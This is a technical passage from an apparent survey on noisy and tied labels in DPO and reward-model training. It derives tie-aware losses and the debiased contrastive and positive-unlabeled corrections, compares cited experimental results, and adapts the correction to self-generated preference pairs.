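In *ROPO*, the damage depended strongly on the task. Flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by 4 to 8 points on the two dialogue datasets, but by 13 points for Mistral and 22 for Llama on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive because it is more objective. The data also contained errors before they flipped any labels. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, 20% random flips would raise the total to 35% rather than 45%, because some flips would correct existing errors (derived).

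More recent experiments show that a standard check can easily miss the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The experiments used DeBERTa (86 million parameters) with five random seeds per condition and Gemma-2 (2 billion) with three. A reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the difference between the two responses' scores in place of the margin.

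| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, DeBERTa | Test pairs ranked differently from the unswapped model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell little at first because it depends only on whether each margin has the right sign. The average margin fell faster, halving at an estimated swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. According to the formula for DPO's optimum, which applies equally to this loss, the margin of any one pair should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower (derived). Gemma's average margin halved at a higher rate than that, so the formula is only a rough guide to a model that has made one pass through a finite dataset. The total noise in these experiments is also uncertain, because Wu puts the noise already in HH-RLHF at 10% to 15%, while Im and Li cite about 25% to 30%.

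Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The gain from picking shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and reached zero at 50%. Yet each reward model's scores for its own picks kept rising with the number of responses available. This test measures agreement with the unswapped model rather than human judgments of quality. Still, a reward model's rising scores for its own picks are weak evidence of improvement.

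The effect of swapping labels also depended on which pairs Wu chose. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In DeBERTa, reversing the large-margin pairs changed the ranking of 23% of test pairs. Reversing the small-margin pairs changed 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from pairs with small margins.

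That explanation is incomplete. A reversed pair with an obvious winner should have a large negative margin and so a large weight under the update formula, which would make errors on easy pairs especially harmful. Im and Li also expect their result to depend only on the average flip rate when pairs have different flip probabilities. Both arguments seem to miss an effect of errors concentrating on a particular kind of pair. The finding is worrying for self-generated data, because a model judging its own responses is most likely to make mistakes when the responses are close in quality.

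### Tied pairs and the coin that marks them

Suppose responses a and b are equally good and a fair coin decides which one to mark as chosen. If m is the margin of a over b, the expected loss is

½ · [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

If a coin flip decides which response is labeled chosen, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − ½, which is zero only at m = 0. The loss there is log 2, or about 0.69, and a margin of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13. The same result holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. SPIN meets this condition once the model writes as its references do, and RLCD meets it when the model ignores the bad prompt.

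On average, then, such ties don't push a new model in any direction. But each tie still produces an update with the full starting weight of 0.5, in favour of a response chosen by coin flip. If 1,000 ties push randomly forwards or backwards along the same line, the net effect is typically about 32 pushes, compared with 1,000 for the same number of correctly ordered pairs (derived). The ties add variance to training, and repeated passes over the data can let the model memorise the coin flips.

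Ties also reduce the margin the model learns from the other pairs. Suppose a share t of pairs are ties, the rest are in the right order, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Half of the ties push the margin up and half push it down, so the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 1 − t/2. A tie therefore reduces the margin as much as half a reversed pair would. In the earlier example of a judge with 80% accuracy, 39% of pairs were tied and 3.6% were reversed. Together they would reduce the margin as much as a 23% noise rate with no ties (derived).

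In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how tied pairs affect ordinary DPO training. They had the model BLOOMZ translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, then used an automatic metric to score the translations against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labeled as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. BLOOMZ was also the model being trained, but these pairs differ from self-generated ones because the scoring relied on reference translations.

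DPO models trained on both ties and clear pairs translated worse than models trained on the clear pairs alone, at nearly every level of divergence from the reference model. The same happened with French-to-English translation and with TL;DR summaries. The models trained with ties also stayed closer to the reference model. The theory predicts this because a zero margin means keeping the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses.

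However, discarding ties doesn't train a model to score equally good responses equally. When a model was trained only on clear pairs, its average margin on new tied pairs was close to zero, but individual margins varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1. In most tied pairs, one response scored much higher than the other, and which one scored higher was nearly random.

### When the marking follows a feature

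The coin may also be biased. Imagine 100 tied pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one in 70, perhaps because the judge likes long answers. If m is the margin of the longer response over the shorter one, the average loss is

−0.7 · log σ(m) − 0.3 · log σ(−m),

which is lowest at σ(m) = 0.7, or m = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The responses are equally good, yet the loss now rewards length. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.85 makes the longer response about 4,800 times as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.5 the factor is 5.4 (derived). These figures assume that the model can express the preference fully and that no other pairs oppose it.

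SPIN can produce a more extreme version of this effect because it always marks the reference as chosen. If the references consistently have some harmless trait that the model's responses lack, such as a particular way of opening, the response with that trait is chosen in every tied pair. No finite margin then minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the model toward the trait even after its answers are as good as the references.

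Removing length bias from the labels may not remove the model's preference for length. In Wu's experiment, a model was trained with half of the labels randomly swapped, so the labels carried no information about which response was better. The model's scores were nearly all the same, but the small differences still correlated with length (rank correlation 0.39). This preference could not have come from the labels, because the random swaps cancel any link between length and being chosen.

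### Losses that allow a tie

If we know which pairs are tied, we can train on them as ties instead of forcing a winner. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models that include a tie as a third outcome. Write λ = exp(r) for the strength of a response with reward r. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, gives

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [(λ₁ + νλ₂)(λ₂ + νλ₁)].

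The idea is that a judge can't perceive a difference below a threshold, α = log ν, and calls those cases ties. Setting ν = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With ν = 2 and equal rewards, y₁ wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = ⅓, a tie has probability 3/(3 × 3) = ⅓, and y₂ wins with the remaining ⅓. If y₁'s reward is higher by 1, it wins 58% of the time, ties 27% and loses 16% (derived; the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

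Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)).

This model reduces to Bradley–Terry when ν = 0. With equal rewards and ν = ½, a win, a loss and a tie each have probability ⅓ (derived). Unlike Rao–Kupper, this model keeps the ratio of wins to losses at λ₁/λ₂ for every ν.

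To turn either model into a DPO loss, we use the margin m as the difference in rewards and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome. For Rao–Kupper this gives

- clear pair: −log σ(m − α),
- tied pair: −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) − log(ν² − 1).

The loss for a tied pair treats both responses alike and is lowest at m = 0. Its update has weight σ(α − m) − σ(α + m), which is zero at m = 0 and otherwise pulls the margin towards zero. At ν = 3 and a margin of 2, the pull is 0.67. In ordinary DPO with coin-flip labels, the average pull at that margin is only 0.38, and individual updates may move the margin away from zero (derived). Davidson's version with ν = 1 pulls more gently, at 0.23. The important gain over coin-flip labels is that a tie always pushes the margin towards zero.

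The experiments used ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. Trained with the tied pairs included, both versions translated and summarised about as well as ordinary DPO did with the ties discarded, while staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at telling clear pairs from ties on new translations. The table gives the results at β = 0.1, with margins as means and standard deviations.

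| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, ties | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper probabilities to classify pairs, and the last row uses Davidson's. The tie-aware losses offer little to someone who only wants better translations, because discarding ties is simpler and works about as well. They are more useful when it matters that the trained model stays close to the reference model, or when it will later have to recognise ties itself.

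The value of ν also needs choosing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn such thresholds from the data when training reward models. The method uses graded comparisons, from "significantly better" through "approximately equal" to "significantly worse", and fits the boundaries between grades along with the rewards. With only three grades and boundaries at −α and α, it gives the same probabilities as Rao–Kupper (derived). It needs regularisation, because otherwise the rewards and boundaries can grow together without limit. The method could suit self-rewarding models, whose judges already give scores and so could supply grades.

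All of these losses need pairs already flagged as ties. A judge flags a tie when it gives two responses the same score. Self-rewarding methods usually drop these pairs, but a tie-aware loss could use them. Chen and colleagues had no such flags for TL;DR, so they trained a model with DPO on all the data and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Removing those pairs improved the summaries, which suggests that a model's own margins can be used to find some ties. Voting can't flag a tie between two wrong answers because one looks like a clear majority and the other like a clear minority, so a tie-aware loss would still treat the pair as a win.

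## The debiased contrastive loss in representation learning

A tie-aware loss works only if something flags the ties first. Around 2020, researchers training image models without labels faced a related problem because they used random images as negatives without knowing which of them were really positives. The debiased contrastive loss estimates how much these false negatives add to the loss on average and subtracts that amount, so it doesn't need to flag any of them.

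### An anchor, a positive and random negatives

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation, which simple programs can use for later tasks. Contrastive learning trains the encoder without labels. Each training step compares an input, called the anchor, with one positive, which should get a similar representation, and N negatives, which should get different ones. For images, the positive is usually a cropped or recoloured copy of the anchor, and the negatives are other images drawn at random from the collection.

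Let f(x) be the representation of x, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two inputs is

s(x, x′) = f(x)·f(x′) / t,

where the product f(x)·f(x′) runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The temperature t is a small number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to the positive and sᵢ for its similarity to negative i, the contrastive loss is

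−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)) ].

The loss falls when the positive moves closer to the anchor or the negatives move farther from it. With a single negative, it equals −log σ(s⁺ − s₁), which is DPO's loss with the margin replaced by a difference in similarity (derived).

Suppose the anchor shows a dog and the collection has ten equally common classes. About one in ten random negatives also shows a dog, so the share of good samples, τ, is 0.1. With 256 negatives per anchor, about 26 are false on average, and the chance of drawing none is about two in a trillion (derived). The loss pushes these dog images away from the anchor, even though a useful representation would place them nearby.

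Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, measured the harm from false negatives on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained one encoder with random negatives and another with negatives from a different class, chosen using the true labels. A simple classifier was considerably more accurate on the second encoder's representations. The second method needs labels, so it is only an ideal to aim for.

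### Subtracting the false negatives

The correction starts from the fact that the unlabeled data are a mixture. Let p be the distribution of all the data, p⁺ the distribution of inputs in the anchor's class, and p⁻ the distribution of inputs in every other class. Then

p(x′) = τ · p⁺(x′) + (1 − τ) · p⁻(x′).

We can sample from p by drawing any image, and roughly from p⁺ by altering the anchor. We can't sample from p⁻ without labels, but we can solve for it:

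p⁻(x′) = [p(x′) − τ · p⁺(x′)] / (1 − τ).

Chuang and colleagues rejected putting this expression into the loss for each of the N negatives and multiplying everything out, because that takes a lot of computation and needs at least N positives. It would also be very unstable. The expansion has N + 1 terms with alternating signs, and at τ = 0.1 and N = 256 the absolute values of their coefficients add up to about 2 × 10²² (derived), so tiny sampling errors would swamp the result.

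They let the number of negatives grow without limit instead. The sum over negatives in the denominator then approaches N times an average, so the loss needs only the mean of exp(s) over true negatives. Because p⁻ is a weighted difference of p and p⁺, this mean is the same weighted difference of their means. With N unlabeled samples uᵢ and M positives vⱼ, the estimate is

g = max { [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(s(x, uᵢ)) − τ · (1/M) Σⱼ exp(s(x, vⱼ)) ] / (1 − τ), exp(−1/t) },

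and the debiased contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + N · g) ].

The second entry in the maximum is a floor. No similarity can be lower than −1/t, so the true mean can't be lower than exp(−1/t). A sampled estimate can fall below that bound, and without the floor the loss might involve the logarithm of a negative number.

In code, the change takes one extra line. The program still computes exp(s) for the positive and the sum of exp(s) over the unlabeled samples. It then subtracts N · τ times the positive's value from that sum, divides the result by 1 − τ, and sets it to N · exp(−1/t) if it is lower than that. The result replaces the original sum in the loss. This version uses the same positive twice (M = 1), so it needs no extra data. Setting τ to zero recovers the standard loss.

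### A worked example

Take t = 0.5, and suppose that exp(s) averages 1.5 over the unlabeled samples and 4.0 over the positives. All figures in this example are derived. With τ = 0.1, the corrected term is

(1.5 − 0.1 × 4.0) / 0.9 = 1.22.

The false negatives had raised the average from 1.22 to 1.5. With τ = 0.4, the same calculation gives

(1.5 − 0.4 × 4.0) / 0.6 = −0.17,

which is impossible for an average of positive numbers. The floor, exp(−2) = 0.14, takes over, as it does for any τ above about 0.35.

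A negative value means that the inputs are inconsistent. If 40% of the unlabeled samples really averaged 4.0, the overall mean would be at least 1.6. τ may be too high, the samples may be too few, or the positives may be unrepresentative, since a cropped copy of a dog photograph probably looks more like the original than a photograph of another dog does. If other dogs averaged 2.5 rather than 4.0, the corrected term at τ = 0.4 would be 0.83, and the floor would not be needed.

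To see the effect on training, suppose there are ten unlabeled samples and one positive with exp(s⁺) = 4.0.

| Loss | Value | Pull on the positive | Total push on unlabeled samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Corrected, τ = 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Corrected, τ = 0.4 (floor) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0 |

The pull and push are the sizes of the loss's derivatives with respect to the similarities. The correction pushes every unlabeled sample away slightly harder than the standard loss does, including the hidden dogs, and compensates with a stronger pull on the positive. Once the floor applies, the unlabeled samples no longer affect the update.

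The correction also magnifies sampling errors. It multiplies an error in the unlabeled mean by 1/(1 − τ) and an error in the positive mean by τ/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.1 these factors are 1.1 and 0.1. At τ = 0.7, the value in the pens and notebooks problem, they are 3.3 and 2.3 (derived). Chuang and colleagues prove a matching bound on the error in the loss, with one term proportional to 1/√N for N unlabeled samples and another proportional to 1/√M for M positives.

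### The root in positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning used the same subtraction before contrastive learning existed. It trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled pool that mixes positives and negatives. It suits problems such as retrieval and outlier detection, where people label what they were looking for and leave everything else unlabeled.

A classifier's risk is its average loss on new data. Write R⁺ₚ for the average loss on positives when the correct answer is "positive", and R⁻ₙ for the average loss on negatives when the correct answer is "negative". The risk is then τR⁺ₚ + (1 − τ)R⁻ₙ. Without labelled negatives, R⁻ₙ is out of reach, but the mixture formula gives

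(1 − τ)R⁻ₙ = R⁻ᵤ − τR⁻ₚ,

where R⁻ᵤ and R⁻ₚ are the average losses from treating the unlabeled samples and the known positives as negatives. The resulting estimate of the risk is unbiased, meaning that for a fixed classifier it is right on average.

During training, however, the classifier isn't fixed. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed that a flexible model can lower the estimated risk by making the subtracted term large. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the model memorises its training data, giving every known positive a score of +10 and every unlabeled sample a score of −10. With the logistic loss, treating the known positives as negatives gives a loss of about 10 each, while treating the unlabeled samples as negatives gives almost none. The estimated risk is about 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5, although a real risk can't be below zero.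 Scores of ±20 would lower the estimate to −10 (derived), even though the model would still wrongly reject every positive in the unlabeled pool.

They replaced the difference with max{0, R⁻ᵤ − τR⁻ₚ} and tested this on separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network had far more parameters than there were labelled examples. With the unbiased estimate, training risk went below zero and test risk rose, whereas with the non-negative estimate test risk stayed low and ended lower than that of a classifier trained on 100 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives. The two estimates behaved identically for a simple linear model, so the problem comes from the network's flexibility.

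The non-negative estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow, provided the true risk on negatives is above zero. When the difference falls too far below zero on a small batch, the algorithm from Kiryo and colleagues also takes a step that raises it again, to undo some of the overfitting. The floor in the contrastive loss only switches the term off. The proposal is still standard. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on both estimators and gives the same reason for preferring the non-negative one.

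PU learning usually treats τ as known, and so does the contrastive correction. Chuang and colleagues suggest estimating it from data or tuning it as a hyperparameter, though tuning requires a way to tell which value works best.

### What the correction achieved

The 2020 results were positive but uneven. On STL10, a set of mostly unlabeled photographs, the correction raised the accuracy of SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, by 4.26 points. Accuracy improved gradually as Chuang and colleagues increased τ from zero. Adding a second positive per anchor helped noticeably, and encoders trained with several positives beat a standard encoder trained for 50% longer.

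ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so there are fewer false negatives to correct. Accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6% with τ = 0.01, which is the true value for 100 equal classes, and only to 73.86% with τ = 0.005. For sentence representations, where the positives were neighbouring sentences from books, the correction with τ = 0.01 improved results on four of six classification tasks and slightly worsened them on the other two.

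Chuang and colleagues also tested the correction on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. On each task, at least one setting of the correction beat the standard loss, but no single setting did so on all six. On three of the tasks, the largest gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the baseline's scores over three runs.

A later replication, in *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable. The debiased loss raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL10 by 1.7 points but lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 0.2. It helped two other image methods on every dataset. Among four datasets of graphs, such as molecules, it raised accuracy on two and lowered it on two, in one case by 2.6 points. The authors were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from the debiased loss.

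Their rival changes the description of the unlabeled pool. The original derivation assumes that the pool follows the full data distribution p. In practice, a training program removes the anchor and its altered copies before it draws negatives, so the pool contains fewer positives than p does. If the program has removed a share c of the positives, the distribution of true negatives becomes

p⁻(x′) = [(1 − τc) · pᵤ(x′) − τ(1 − c) · p⁺(x′)] / (1 − τ),

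where pᵤ is the distribution of what remains. With c = 0 this is the original formula, and with c = 1 every remaining sample is a true negative. In the worked example with τ = 0.1, setting c to 0.1 changes the corrected term only from 1.22 to 1.25. With τ = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the term is 0.67 instead of an impossible −0.17 (derived). Wang, Du and colleagues report gains of 1.6 to 3.5 points over the original correction with SimCLR. The best values of c were small, so the change in the formula hardly seems large enough to explain such gains, and tuning two settings instead of one may have contributed.

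### When the share differs from one anchor to the next

The derivation uses one τ for every anchor, which is exact only if all classes are equally common. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that among their datasets only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 meet this condition. The correction still helped on several others, so it can work when classes are moderately imbalanced.

Medical images are a harder case. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, matched chest X-rays with sentences from radiologists' reports. Common findings each appear in 10% to 25% of the reports, while many specific findings are rare. A random X-ray is therefore much more likely to be a false negative for "the heart is enlarged" than for a collapsed area at the top of the left lung. With a constant τ, the correction traded off recognising broad conditions against retrieving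 rare ones.

The paper proves that a wrong τ adds an error proportional to the average of

| 1/(1 − guessed τ) − 1/(1 − true τ) |.

Guessing τ = 0.2 when the truth is 0.1 changes the factor 1/(1 − τ) by 0.14. Guessing 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 changes it by 1.67, which is 12 times as much (derived). An estimate of τ that is accurate enough when false negatives are rare may therefore be useless when they are common.

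The method gives each anchor its own τ by assuming that common findings have common descriptions. A language model computes the probability of the sentence, and the method sets τ to a · (probability)ᵏ, where a and k are tuned. The clearest evidence for separate values comes from a controlled test on CIFAR-10, where experimenters removed some images from five of the ten classes. Using the true τ for each class consistently gave better representations than using either of two constant values or no correction. This test used the true class frequencies, so it supports the principle but doesn't measure how well a language model estimates those frequencies.

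### The hardest negatives are the likeliest to be false

The encoder learns little from most random negatives because they are too easy. It already places a photograph of a ship far from one of a dog, but it may still place a wolf close to the dog, which makes the wolf a more useful, or "hard", negative. However, the images closest to a dog are often of other dogs, and these are false negatives.

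*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) weights each unlabeled sample in proportion to exp(h · s), where h sets the preference for hard negatives. The paper writes h as β, which is unrelated to DPO's β. The method then subtracts the positives as before. Setting h = 0 gives the original debiased loss.

In the worked example, this preference quickly gives false negatives more weight as h increases. If exp(s) is 4.0 for every sample in the anchor's class and 1.22 for every other sample, with τ = 0.1, the false negatives carry 10% of the weight at h = 0, 27% at h = 1 and 54% at h = 2 (derived).

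The correction only partly accounts for this increase, because the published formula subtracts the positives with weight τ at every value of h, even though their actual weight rises with h. At h = 1 in this example, the formula gives a mean of 1.74 for true negatives instead of 1.22. A weight of 0.27 would give the correct mean (derived).

Robinson and colleagues found that preferring hard negatives more strongly did not always improve the representations. When they used labels to pick real positives from the anchor's class, accuracy rose steadily with h until it levelled off, even though the negatives remained unlabeled. They conclude that altered copies are poor substitutes for real positives, so the subtraction leaves many false negatives. This result suggests that the quality of the positives matters more than the fixed weight in the formula.

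At moderate settings, combining hard negatives with the correction worked well. With 510 negatives, it improved on standard SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, and on the correction alone by 3.2 and 1.9 points. On tinyImageNet, the correction alone raised accuracy only from 53.4% to 53.7%, while combining it with hard negatives raised accuracy to 57.0%. For sentences, any τ above zero caused numerical problems, so those experiments used hard negatives without the correction.

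### Finding and relabeling false negatives

One can also look for the false negatives and relabel them instead of correcting an average. Recent work on text retrieval does this with language models as judges. A retrieval model learns to find passages that answer a query. For each query, the training data usually contains one or two passages that people marked as relevant and a set of hard negatives that a search program ranked highly. People read only a few passages for each query, so many of the supposed negatives are relevant.

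Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to screen the hard negatives in seven training sets, then used the stronger GPT-4o to check the queries it flagged. In MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, GPT-4o judged that 326,301 of 485,823 training examples contained at least one false negative, or about 67% (calculated from these counts; the paper's text gives 56%). In SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

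They compared three remedies by training two retrieval models, E5 with 110 million parameters and Qwen2.5-7B with about 7.6 billion. The scores below are nDCG@10, averaged over 16 datasets from the retrieval benchmark BEIR. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant passages come first among the top ten.

| Training data | E5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.508 | 0.504 |
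| Examples with a false negative dropped | 0.506 | not tested |
| Only the false negatives dropped | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| False negatives relabeled as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabeling raised E5's score by 0.7 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.4, on a scale of 100. Dropping the false negatives helped one model slightly and hurt the other. Relabeling may work better than dropping because it gives the model new positives to learn from. On the seven BEIR datasets unlike anything in the training data, relabeling raised the scores by 2.0 and 1.3 points.

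The labels behind these gains were imperfect. GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors on 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors were misreadings. When a query asked which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. In another case the original label was wrong. The query asked when the leading ice hockey league began, but the passage marked as relevant gave the founding date of one team, while a passage treated as a negative gave the right year, 1917. Many MS MARCO queries were so vague that several passages answered them equally well.

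*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats passages that are better than the marked positive differently from those that are only partly relevant. An open model, Qwen3-32B, copies out the part of each passage that answers the query and ranks these excerpts. *ARHN* then relabels a negative as a positive if it ranks above the marked positive, removes it from the training set if it ranks lower but still contains an answer, and keeps it as a negative if it contains no answer. The first two cases roughly correspond to reversed and tied pairs.

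The reported BEIR average rose from 0.508 to 0.521 for E5 and from 0.546 to 0.554 for a larger model based on Mistral-7B. However, the E5 scores for relabeling alone match, to three decimals on all 16 datasets, those that Thakur and colleagues published for dropping the negatives flagged by GPT-4o-mini. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match this closely, so a copying error seems likely and the E5 figures need checking. The match undermines the claim that relabeling and filtering work much better together than separately, at least for E5.

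Relabeling also depends on a capable judge. When the smaller Qwen3-8B did the labeling, E5 scored 0.501, below the 0.508 it reached on the unchanged data. Qwen3-8B relabeled 3.1 of 10 negatives per query as positives, compared with 1.6 for Qwen3-32B, and it agreed less with human assessors (kappa 0.31, compared with 0.37).

The choice between relabeling and the debiased correction therefore depends on which one's requirements can be met. Relabeling can treat each false negative individually, but it needs a judge that is more accurate than the existing labels, and for self-generated preference pairs the only judge may be the model being trained. The correction doesn't require judging individual samples, but it needs an estimate of τ and known positives that resemble the false negatives.

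## Carrying the correction over to preference pairs

The debiased loss that Chuang and colleagues built for image encoders relies on a mixture with a known share of good samples. Preference pairs can provide such a mixture, with the prompt as the anchor, the chosen response as the positive, and the rejected response as a random draw from a pool in which a share τ of the responses is good.

### Deriving the corrected loss

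Write r(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so that the margin is m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). Assume for now that the chosen response is always good. For one prompt, consider three averages of DPO's loss −log σ(m):

- L_pool, when the rejected response is a random draw from the pool
- L_good, when it is another good response
- L_bad, when it is a bad response.

We want to minimise L_bad, but we can't compute it without knowing which draws are bad. A draw is good with probability τ, so

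L_pool = τ · L_good + (1 − τ) · L_bad,

and therefore

L_bad = (L_pool − τ · L_good) / (1 − τ).

This derivation follows the steps of PU learning. In the pens and notebooks problem, τ is 0.7. Suppose the model gives every good solution a reward 2 higher than every bad one. A good solution paired with a bad one then has a loss of 0.127, and two good solutions have a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The pool average is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 0.127 = 0.523. The corrected loss is (0.523 − 0.485)/0.3 = 0.127, which matches the loss for a good solution paired with a bad one (all figures in this example are derived).

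The formula needs a value of τ and at least two good responses to the same prompt. Voting can supply the responses, since it counts every response with the majority answer as good. SPIN has only one reference response per prompt, so it can't compute L_good.

### What the subtraction changes

At the start of training, updates from tied pairs cancel on average, so subtracting L_good has no average effect. The correction then only multiplies the update by 1/(1 − τ), or 3.3 at τ = 0.7 (derived). This restores the weight that a prompt loses when most of its pairs are tied, but it also makes the random updates from those ties 3.3 times as large.

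Later in training, subtracting L_good can push the model to give two good responses different rewards, because L_good is lowest when their rewards are equal. The same term inside L_pool cancels this effect when the averages are exact, but with a finite dataset, training can lower the loss this way, as Kiryo and colleagues found in PU learning. For example, if the model gives one known good response a reward of +10 and another −10, their loss averaged over both orders is 10. If it also pushes the pool samples far below both, L_pool is almost zero and the corrected loss is about −0.7 × 10/0.3 = −23 (derived).

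Their remedy, a clamp at zero, carries over:

L = max{0, L_pool − τ · L_good} / (1 − τ).

Chance alone can make the estimate negative, which triggers the clamp, and the batch then produces no update. In the example, the estimate is −0.06 if six of the ten draws are good instead of seven. The estimate is negative 35% of the time with ten draws and about 12% of the time with 64 (derived).

### Where the mapping strains

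A single τ describes a set of problems poorly. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with τ = 0.9, half are hard, with τ = 0.1, and the correction uses the average of 0.5 for all of them. On the easy prompts, L_good keeps a weight of 0.8, so most of the effect of the ties remains. On the hard prompts, its weight is −0.8, so the loss rewards the model for scoring equally good solutions differently (derived).

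Giving each prompt its own τ helps, but very low and very high values remain difficult. At τ = 0.05, only 6% of prompts yield at least two good responses in eight samples. At τ = 0.95, 66% of prompts yield no bad response, and the correction multiplies any sampling error in L_pool by 20 (derived).

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a varying share matters. They trained reward models on signals such as whether a user copied a response. A copied response counts as good, but an uncopied one counts as unlabeled rather than bad, because users often copy useful facts and rarely copy conversation. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates for each response how likely a satisfied user is to leave such a signal. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explains.

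| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled treated as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| PU correction, no clamp | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| PU correction, clamped | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The clamp helped a little on every dataset, and ImplicitRM outperformed both corrections. Freezing the part of ImplicitRM that estimates users' willingness to act lowered R² to between 0.22 and 0.65. However, the experiments used simulated user actions and tested reward models rather than models trained with DPO.

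A more serious problem for self-generated pairs is that the "known" good responses are guesses. In the version of the pens and notebooks problem where the model succeeds on 30% of its tries, if all the failures give 17, the vote picks 17. Since 70% of the samples agree with the vote, 0.7 looks like a sensible value for τ. The subtracted term in the corrected formula is then the loss between two wrong solutions. Subtracting it removes all the tied pairs and leaves only the reversed ones, at full weight (derived). The correction would train the model against the right answer more than three times as strongly as uncorrected DPO does at the start.

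The known good responses must also resemble the good ones hidden in the pool. If the chosen responses all come from one source and the pool from another, the two may differ in style. That difference appears in L_pool but not in L_good, where both responses come from the first source. Subtracting L_good therefore doesn't remove the push towards the first source's style, even if τ is exactly right. Voting is safer here because the same model writes all the responses.

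DPO's single rejected response makes the algebra easier than in the contrastive case. The loss is already an average over pairs, so the subtraction is exact and doesn't need the number of negatives to grow without limit. But a single draw is a noisy sample of the pool. With N pool samples uᵢ and M other good responses vⱼ for each prompt, one could use the contrastive form instead:

−log [ exp(r(y⁺)) / (exp(r(y⁺)) + N · g) ],

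g = max{ [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(uᵢ)) − τ · (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(vⱼ)) ] / (1 − τ), 0 }.

A response's probability can fall towards zero, so r, unlike similarity in the image loss, has no lower limit, and the floor is therefore zero (derived).

### Hard rejected responses and false ones

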